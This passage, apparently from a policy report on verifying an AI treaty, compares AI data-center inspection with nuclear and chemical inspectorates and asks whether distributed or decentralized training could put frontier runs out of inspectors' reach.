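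Network taps give inspectors only hashes, but the company has to store the traffic, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as anyone might ask to check it. AI companies would have to keep what people wrote, whereas the EU directive that the Court of Justice struck down in 2014 made phone companies keep only records of who contacted whom. Many AI companies already store conversations, but users could lose the option of having them deleted. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to recheck old records with newer software, which is a reason to keep them longer. A short storage limit would protect users better but leave inspectors less time to discover cheating.

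The MIRI draft would give inspectors their most direct access to personal data when they review training runs. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance and give officials supervised access to all the training code and data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. The MIRI team estimates that 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, which costs less than $6,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A hospital group that trained a model on patient records could easily spend more. The draft would require a log of who looked at the data, forbid inspectors to take any away, and allow exemptions for medical technology and other uses that officials consider safe. Without an exemption, officials working for two governments could still look through the patients' records.

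Privacy-preserving methods are meant to let inspectors check a computation without seeing the data. Confidential computing uses a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing its inputs. Rival states could also build and guard a neutral data center together and rerun sensitive work there. Confidential computing is the closest to use, since some leading AI chips already support it, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government, and they call computers that both sides would trust for reruns "a tall order." *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes ways to recompute sampled outputs without either side trusting the other's hardware, either inside guarded enclosures or with zero-knowledge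 proofs. Cankaya's sealed room is based on the same principle and would use such proofs only once they mature. These are serious designs, but a treaty signed in 2026 could not count on any of them to protect users from a hostile intelligence service.

Even in a perfectly sealed room, what has to be checked depends on the limit being enforced. To enforce a limit on training, the software only needs to confirm that the chips ran an approved model as declared, and what the user wanted is irrelevant. To enforce a limit on inference, such as a ban on using AI to design better AI, a person or a program has to read users' messages. A student fixing a homework program and a researcher improving a training method may use the same model on the same chips, with the same pattern of power use, so only their messages distinguish them.

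The MIRI team concedes that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures." In August 2025 they thought it reasonable to concentrate on training, because existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. If Amodei is right about how much AI now speeds up its own development, that judgment is already out of date. The team also warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as capabilities advanced.

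AI companies already have tools for reading messages, which they use to scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons. In Cankaya's design, AI programs in the sealed room could screen sampled messages for banned uses, and governments could update the software to change what they screen for. Inspectors would still visit the same building, but they would be checking what its users had asked for, without any reason to suspect those users.

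## How does this compare with nuclear, chemical and other inspections?

Governments already send inspectors into thousands of nuclear plants, chemical works and slaughterhouses. Their long record gives anyone designing an AI inspectorate a good idea of how many people and how much money the work takes, and it includes several well-documented failures.

### Existing inspectorates in numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. It reports carrying out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, or a little more than two per location. The IAEA's *Safeguards* puts the number of core inspectors at about 275, in a department of some 870 people. The agency reports that inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 checks in 2023, or about four and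 a half days per check.

Between visits, the IAEA monitors sites with surveillance cameras and with seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or moved a machine. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its regular budget for 2026 includes €171.4 million for nuclear verification, or about €130,000 per location.

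The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention with a smaller staff. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the number of inspectors at about 100. An OPCW budget decision (2025) provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and €33.2 million for all verification. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are open to inspection, so at that rate the average site would be visited about once every 24 years, though inspectors go much more often to plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals. National governments collect the declarations. The UK government collects them from about 350 organisations a year, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

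Treaties between Washington and Moscow covered fewer sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side could have up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile factories. Americans spent 13 years checking what left the plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The treaty also allowed short-notice inspections of other listed sites, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the five after that, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

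New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). American inspectors had 35 Russian sites to cover, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so they could visit each site about once every two years on average.

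The most intensive inspections are domestic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept at least two resident inspectors working full time at each nuclear power station. The Department of Agriculture must have inspectors present whenever a slaughterhouse operates, and they examine every carcass. Its inspectors also visit meat-processing plants at least once a shift.

| Regime | Sites | Inspectors | Visits | Yearly cost |
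|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Over 1,300 | About 275 | About 3,000 a year | €171 million |
| OPCW, chemical industry | Roughly 5,000 | About 100 | 210 in 2026 | €33 million, including other verification |
| INF factory monitoring | One on each side | Up to 30 on each side | Continuous | Each government paid for its own |
| New START | 35 in Russia | Small visiting teams | 18 a year on each side | Each government paid for its own |
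| US nuclear power stations | More than 50 | At least two per site | Continuous | Mostly fees from plant owners |
| US meat and poultry plants | More than 6,000 | Around 7,000 | At least daily when operating | About $1.2 billion |

### How many inspectors would AI need?

The earlier estimates of the number of AI data centers worldwide range from roughly 210 to 1,200. Two resident inspectors at each would require roughly 420 to 2,400 people. Even the larger figure is about a third of the staff the United States uses to inspect meat.

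Two people can't watch a building day and night, though. Keeping one post staffed for all 168 hours of a week takes about five people, allowing for leave and training. Two posts per site, perhaps one for each of two rival governments, would take 2,100 people for 210 sites and 12,000 for 1,200.

The IAEA's verification budget is about €200,000 per member of its safeguards staff, including travel and equipment. At that rate, 420 people would cost €84 million a year, 2,400 would cost €480 million, and 12,000 would cost €2.4 billion. At 2025 prices, €480 million would buy fewer than 20,000 H100s. Some inspectors would cost far more than the average. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Judging whether training code matches its declaration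 might require such an engineer, though counting chips and checking seals doesn't. A hundred of these engineers at $1 million each would add $100 million. A harder problem than the cost is that many would expect to return to the companies they had inspected.

Governments could also do without resident inspectors. At the IAEA's rate of visits, 210 sites would need about 480 checks a year. 1,200 sites would need about 2,800, slightly less than the agency's current workload. Cameras and meters would have to monitor the sites between visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor relying first on continuous remote monitoring, with visits to follow up anything odd. In their database of 33 treaties, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other directly.

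These totals leave out small sites. The MIRI draft agreement would cover any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. If 1% of the compute operating in September 2026 sat in clusters of 100 chips, there would be 3,200 such clusters, and nobody would station resident inspectors at each one. Inspectors could visit a sample every year, as the OPCW does, but one visit every couple of decades would not deter someone whose training run takes four months.

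Staff and money are not a serious obstacle, at least for the large sites. But governments sometimes fail to pay for inspections they have agreed to. When the OPCW's members adopted their latest budget, 32 of them were behind on their contributions. IAEA staff told Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, that flat budgets and inflation had cut their funding in real terms.

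### Checking an industry or checking a rival

The regimes in the table do two different jobs. The IAEA checks a country's civilian nuclear industry and tries to detect in time whether anyone has diverted enough material for a weapon. Under arms control treaties, rival states check each other's compliance with negotiated limits. These checks can be extremely intrusive, as at Votkinsk, or entirely remote, as with the international network of sensors that listens for nuclear tests. Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, complain that people who borrow from nuclear history for AI often switch between the two jobs without noticing.

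The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, accept inspections voluntarily and only at selected facilities. Those two countries are the ones an AI treaty would most need to cover. Although the IAEA's coverage of 1,300 locations is good evidence that an international body can run inspections on this scale, it gives little reason to expect that the United States and China would submit to them.

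Two other regimes come closer. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member, and its inspectors visit private plants in both the United States and China. Brazil and Argentina, which both had secretive nuclear programs in the 1970s and 1980s, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear sites. So former rivals can inspect each other's civilian industry, although these two had already decided not to build a bomb.

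Panda and McKeon argue that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and they expect the same for AI. New START's history supports their argument. The inspectors' equipment worked, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia later refused to resume them, and in 2023 it suspended its participation. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Access that reassures can also reveal secrets

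In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side wanted a way to investigate suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept from a system that also gave the other side opportunities to spy. Neither came from a technical expert, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out.

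Daley takes his explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare. A government has to see enough of a rival's weapons program to be confident that the rival is complying. But what it sees may also help it win a war, for example by revealing what to bomb. Sometimes one side needs more access than the other can safely give. No agreement is then possible, even if both would prefer to stop arming.

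The fear of spying is reasonable. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN sent inspectors to Iraq to find and destroy banned weapons. US officials later acknowledged that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government's communications. This abused inspection powers, although it targeted a government and not the public.

AI inspections would reveal less about the location of sites than missile inspections do, because satellites already show where the largest data centers are. But the secrets inside a data center are easier to steal. A stolen model file is the finished product, unlike anything an inspector could carry away from a missile site, and a good training method may fit on a page of notes.

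Daley considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a threshold. He argues that more access exposes more secrets, but protecting those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI tools help inspectors find cheating in records, but also help them infer things the records were never meant to disclose. Opponents at home can use any remaining doubt to demand more access. He adds that a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to accept any monitoring.

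Lawfare suggests, more hopefully, that privacy-preserving computation would let the two governments check each other without revealing their secrets. Nuclear inspectors had no such option, because anyone who examines a weapon learns something about it. If these methods withstand attack by an intelligence service, they will ease the trade-off considerably. They still wouldn't hide how many chips a country has or how it powers and cools them, which a military planner would want to know.

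In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI hardware would be no worse than those managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing secure, private and affordable ways to check chips, most of which are still at the laboratory stage.

### What inspectors missed

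Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. About twice a year in the 1980s, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found all the uranium that Iraq had declared. In other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. One of their methods used large electromagnets, a 1940s technique that foreign experts considered obsolete. The inspectors had no practical way to enter buildings that Iraq hadn't declared. They learned the scale of the program only after Iraq lost the war in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to let them go anywhere.

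The inspectors had counted correctly, but their job covered only what the government chose to show them. An AI treaty that checked only declared data centers would have the same flaw.

The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers in the countries that accept it. Those governments must describe every building on a nuclear site and report uranium mines, makers of important equipment such as centrifuge parts, and research on nuclear fuel even if it uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit such places with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours'. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for uranium particles, and may ask to take samples anywhere in the country.

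By the end of June 2025, 144 states had the protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Inspectors don't often use the short-notice visits. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 of them that year, 6% of all checks in the field. Even when inspectors find nothing suspicious, the agency may still be unable to rule out undeclared material. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol. The agency concluded that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it had not finished looking for anything undeclared.

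This is a case of inspection powers growing after a failure, as critics of an AI treaty would predict. Inspectors gained access to more buildings, companies and research. Almost thirty years later, their work still concerns the nuclear industry, and most people never notice it. The agency could look for hidden programs without following people, partly because enriching uranium takes special equipment and leaves particles that a laboratory can detect years afterward.

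Syria shows that inspectors may know a declaration is false and still be unable to correct it. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries helped to destroy. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) describes the following 12 years as a period of "obstruction and deception" by the former government, and adds that the attempt to mislead the organization failed. But inspectors could not search properly until that government fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) reported that in November 2025 and January 2026 they visited eight undeclared locations possibly linked to the weapons program. An earlier sample from one of them had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent.

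The convention does allow challenge inspections for such cases, but no member has requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to use this right when the suspect has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia. This reluctance would be a bigger problem for AI, because the most likely suspects include the two great powers. The researchers suggest that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so no government has to make an accusation.

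Inspectors in Iran had measured the country's enriched uranium before they lost track of it. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. After US and Israeli attacks, Iran did not tell the agency how much of it had survived or where it was, according to Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian sites.

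A chip registry could go out of date in the same way. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data center, everyone would know at once that something was wrong, but within a few months outsiders could not be sure where the chips were or what they had been used to train.

### Where AI is harder and easier

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment on the main export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. An inspectorate could cover those few AI companies more thoroughly than the IAEA covers makers of nuclear equipment. Belfield's proposals assume that developers will keep needing huge, concentrated computing power. He says the proposals would be much less attractive if distributed training or better algorithms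 changed this.

The chips themselves are a harder case, because the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work. American inspectors at the Votkinsk factory faced a similar problem on a small scale. The factory was still allowed to make the SS-25, a long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the inspectors x-rayed containers large enough to hold an SS-20. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the website LessWrong, contrasts this with computers, where an agreement would have to allow some uses of a machine and forbid others. An x-ray of a chip can't show whether it trained a medical model or a cyberweapon.

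Chemical inspectors have the most experience with this difficulty. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a common ingredient in making plastics, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies produce it but requires them to declare large quantities, which inspectors check. A chemist can identify phosgene from a sample, but no laboratory test shows whether an AI model is dangerous, so inspectors would have to judge what it can do. Methods for inspecting AI would also go out of date quickly. The convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months.

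Training an AI model also leaves no physical residue for inspectors to sample, as nuclear work does. If a company deletes a secretly trained model and its logs, an inspector who visits a year later will find only ordinary chips in racks. Any proof would have to come from records made at the time, a copy of the model, or the people who worked on it. Continuous monitoring is therefore more important than in the nuclear industry, and investigators who arrive late have more reason to question employees and read their messages.

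Data centers also serve the public, as nuclear power stations do, but electricity carries no information about the person who uses it. The remote monitoring that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would use data on electricity, chip exports and patterns of cloud use. The first two describe facilities and goods, but the cloud data could describe individual customers if it were detailed enough. None of the nuclear or missile inspectorates in the table collects anything comparable.

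### Evaluators inside American companies

The United States may get on-site oversight of AI without a treaty. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how quickly a company's models gain new capabilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The article also covers two rival proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Both would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and Schiff's would require approval before a company released an advanced model. As of December 4, 2026, none of the three is law.

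The evaluators in the SAFE AI draft resemble resident inspectors at nuclear power stations and the bank supervisors Amodei used as his model. They would work with a handful of companies and could follow research that counting chips would miss. As in Amodei's plan, they would not affect the public, unless they also had access to users' conversations.

But these inspectors would work for the U.S. government, so China would have no more reason to trust their reports than Washington had to trust Soviet inspectors at Soviet missile factories. A treaty would need foreign or international staff in the same buildings, or a way to check the Americans' work. The domestic program could still help by training inspectors and showing companies that they can admit outsiders without losing their secrets.

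## Does distributed training put frontier AI out of inspectors' reach?

Data-center inspection works best when a whole training run takes place in one large building. If developers could split a run among many sites, each site could be smaller, and inspectors might not find them all. The problem this poses for inspectors depends heavily on who splits the run and what hardware they use. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, recommend distinguishing distributed from decentralized training. In distributed training, one organization spreads a run over several distant data centers. In decentralized training, many independent participants contribute machines without a central organization coordinating them. Those machines may be small clusters of data-center chips or volunteers' home computers.

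### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to split a training run across sites is to give each site a full copy of the model. The sites then have to combine their corrections after every step, as groups of chips do inside one building. These exchanges are very large because they include a correction for every parameter (each of the numbers that make up the model).

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a large model over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters. Each training step would require sending and receiving a 32-bit correction for every parameter, a total of 43 trillion bits, which would take about eight days. The training run had around 235,000 steps, so it would last more than 5,000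 years. To finish each exchange within ten minutes, developers would have to limit the model to about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

### Giant data centers with their own cables

A large company can solve this problem by buying faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and could complete a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days.

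Each training step would take about 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for the data exchange that follows. A signal crosses the network's 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber in 24 milliseconds, well within that allowance. The amount of data is harder to handle. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, so each link would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The run would take at most 5% longer than on a single campus.

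This plan uses ordinary training, with an exchange after every step, so it does not depend on any new algorithm. Companies have already started training this way. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, although neither company has said how far apart the data centers were. Nvidia has tested training between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get enough electricity for one, and to link several sites for clusters of more than 10 gigawatts.

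Inspectors could still find all of these sites, because even the smallest would have 300 megawatts, nearly twice the average in Epoch AI's database of known AI data centers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, MIRI, May 2026) also concludes that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data center.

If developers can spread a training run across several sites, checking each site separately against a training threshold is not enough. Only two known sites could host a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP alone, but ten linked sites with 84,000 H100-equivalents each could do the same work, and there may be 40 to 100 sites of at least that size worldwide. A treaty would have to limit the whole run, and inspectors would need to know which sites were working together. This is more work than checking two campuses, but it still involves only the declared facilities of a few large companies.

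### Training with fewer exchanges

Small participants can't lay their own cables, so they have to send less data. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far each parameter has moved:

shared change = average across sites of (value now − value at the last exchange)

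Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00. After 500 steps, it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The changes are −0.10 and −0.06, so the average change is −0.08, and simple averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which produces a better model than simple averaging. Both sites then continue from the new value. Because they exchange data every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less of it, and the DiLoCo team found only a small loss in quality.

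Developers can also compress what they send. In Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized training run so far, the software divided the corrections into blocks of 4,096 and kept only the 64 largest in each block. It rounded each of these to 2 bits and used another 12 bits to record its position, so a block took up 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072, which is 146 times less. The software saved what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round's corrections, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

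Under the original DiLoCo, a slow site still held up all the others. Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets each site keep training at its own pace. A central program waits briefly for slow sites, then merges the changes from those that have reported, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that, in simulations, this reduced the bandwidth needed to train across eight data centers from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Douillard's team also trained a real 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

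Google developed the method mainly because chips break. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, one fails about every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of that situation. A system with eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of its capacity on useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could continue without its broken chips. The new method can also combine old and new chips in one run and use spare capacity at distant sites.

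All of this could happen inside Google's declared data centers, but it would still make an inspector's job harder. The slow links that Scher and Thiergart proposed to prevent large-scale training would carry 100 megabytes (0.8 gigabits) per second, almost the same as the bandwidth in Google's simulation. A larger model would need more bandwidth, but inspectors could not rely on slow links alone to keep sites from cooperating.

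### What splitting a run costs

Models that Google trained on eight groups of chips averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

The loss gets larger as more sites take part, because each copy of the model develops in its own direction between exchanges. Using earlier experiments with DiLoCo, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, the penalty for 10,000 sites is:

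1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6

A training run spread over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in one place to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has tried a run with anything close to 10,000 sites. The extra compute needed could be smaller for very large models, or larger once developers add heavy compression.

A sixfold penalty would raise the number of H100-equivalents needed to train Grok 4 in 100 days from 84,000 to about 500,000. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but does not reduce the amount they need. A chip registry would therefore still be useful when a data-center list was not, because a developer would have to obtain more chips to spread out a run than to keep it in a single building.

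### The record so far

Training a typical language model takes a number of FLOP roughly equal to six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are fragments of text usually a little shorter than a word. The table compares decentralized runs, and one smaller demonstration, with a very large conventional run from about the same time, using this rule or published estimates.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Conventional run | Gap |
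|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 630 times |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 times |
| Orion-100B | June 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 760,000 times |

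The gaps for 2026 are probably too small, because they are measured against Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, the gap for Covenant-72B was closer to 3,000 times by March. However, a model does not need the largest training run to be among the most capable. Rahman estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, also from the summer of 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 140 times Covenant's total.

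The startup Prime Intellect organized INTELLECT-1, which used up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging results, so their chips were computing 82% of the time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of communication. That raised the share to 94.5%, even though the model was seven times as large. Communication over ordinary internet connections was no longer the main limit at this size.

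Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run. Software scored each participant's corrections and rewarded useful ones through Bittensor, a blockchain network. At least 70 participants took part, at most 20 at a time. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, scored 65.6% but did better than Covenant on several other tests. Consilience, trained with more than half as much compute as Covenant, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the score expected from guessing among four options.

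Each Covenant participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. Eight B200s have more computing capacity than 16 H100s, the MIRI draft's threshold for a covered chip cluster, so each participant's server would have counted as one. Clark's *ImportAI 449* puts the total at around 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model, and calls the result "a long way from the frontier."

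No distributed run since March appears to have used more total compute than Covenant. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developers stopped training it after two days, when it had used about 1/700 of Covenant's compute. They wanted to show that they could divide the model among distant machines, so that no participant had to hold a full copy. The system trained at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data-center setup. It sent data over the open internet, but all 48 of its chips were in five American data centers.

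The Bittensor network that hosted Covenant has since produced a smaller model, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Its planned successor has 110 billion parameters, but these were still random, untrained values when greyAll posted a copy as *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. By comparison, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open run that would use about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant's total. A single donation of computing time from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife was enough for that run.

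### When would decentralized training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. But they were growing faster. Since 2020, decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year:

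years to parity = log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5

Epoch AI's own estimate is that distributed training would take five and a half years to catch up with frontier training, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000-fold. The two would then be level in 2030 or 2031.

There are good reasons not to take this date literally. Frontier runs would also grow more than 3,000-fold over the five years. To match them, a decentralized network would need the equivalent of roughly 260 million H100s for 100 days, about eight times all the AI compute in the world in September 2026. The world's stock is growing quickly, but volunteers and small companies would have to gather a large amount of it.

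Recent growth has also been slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 15 months later, or a little over fivefold growth a year. At that rate, decentralized training would keep pace with the frontier but never catch up. Two runs are weak evidence of a new trend, though, and one wealthy backer could change the growth rate.

### Could anyone gather enough machines?

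Epoch AI expects developers to find ways around limited bandwidth, but doubts that decentralized projects can assemble enough chips. The largest active network it found, which trained Covenant, had an effective speed about 300 times lower than that of a frontier data center. There is plenty of hardware in principle, since even the largest data center at the time held less than 2% of the world's AI compute and many chips elsewhere may sit idle for long periods. But a decentralized project would have to persuade thousands of owners to contribute their chips.

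Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, used computers lent by the public to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak, it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's training run. This is 20 times the limit in the MIRI draft but only a fifth of California's threshold.

The figure is also optimistic. Folding@home had around 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, but its total speed only matched that of about 2,400 H100s at 16-bit precision. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying its speed directly to AI, because training is a very different kind of computation. Protein simulations can run separately for long periods, whereas machines that train a model together have to keep exchanging corrections.

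Volunteers have trained small models. Pluralis, a startup, used more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips around the world to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters. A home computer has too little memory for the whole model, so each handled only part of it.

Bitcoin shows what people will build when they expect to make money. Its network has about $30 billion of equipment, according to Epoch AI. The machines can't be used for AI training, but the same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centers, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's. From these two comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that today's distributed training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

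Decentralized training at the upper end would require investors to put tens of billions of dollars into a less efficient method. Anyone with that much money could build an ordinary data center and train a better model. A profitable network might also come to include large sites that inspectors could find, since large operators usually pay less for electricity and maintenance. Epoch AI does not expect decentralized runs to reach the frontier this decade.

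Reinforcement learning could be an exception, because it is easier to spread out than the first stage of training. Machines can generate attempts at a task separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, and send back only the results. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using output from more than 800 machines to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the original model, though Kryś and colleagues say the decentralized method may not be the cause. The company then trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

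### Reaching a threshold is easier than reaching the frontier

Epoch AI compares decentralized training with a frontier that keeps advancing. A treaty would hold the legal frontier at the training threshold, so decentralized projects would only have to reach that threshold to catch up. Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow. The table shows how long after March 2026 a record decentralized training run would reach each of two possible limits.

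| Threshold | If runs grow fivefold a year | If runs grow 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft) | 5 to 6 months | 3 months |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |

By this calculation, a decentralized run could already have passed the MIRI limit, though none appears to have done so. A treaty with a threshold as high as California's would have a few years before such runs became a concern. Better algorithms could make smaller runs dangerous in the meantime.

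Today's projects are easy to notice because they advertise for participants and publish their results. They also depend on companies that governments can regulate. Covenant's participants exchanged their corrections through storage provided by Cloudflare, an American internet company, so a court order to Cloudflare could have interrupted the run. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training system was fully decentralized as of mid-2025. But some developers want to build one that runs without a central server or organizer. Governments would then have no obvious person or company to order to stop it.

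Rahman judged it feasible to deliberately avoid training thresholds, at a cost of about $1.6 million for the lowest and $3.8 billion for the highest. Thousands of companies could afford the first amount, but only governments and very large companies could afford the second. A treaty with a high threshold could therefore concentrate on large facilities and the few actors rich enough to evade it. A treaty with a threshold as low as MIRI's would have far more potential violators, and inspecting large data centers would not be enough to find them.

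## How long would inspecting only large facilities be enough?

Critics' strongest argument is that better algorithms and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, which spreading a training run over many sites does not do. If that compute falls every year, the smallest cluster that could be dangerous keeps shrinking. Inspectors who started with giant data centers would have to move on to server rooms and eventually to ordinary computers.

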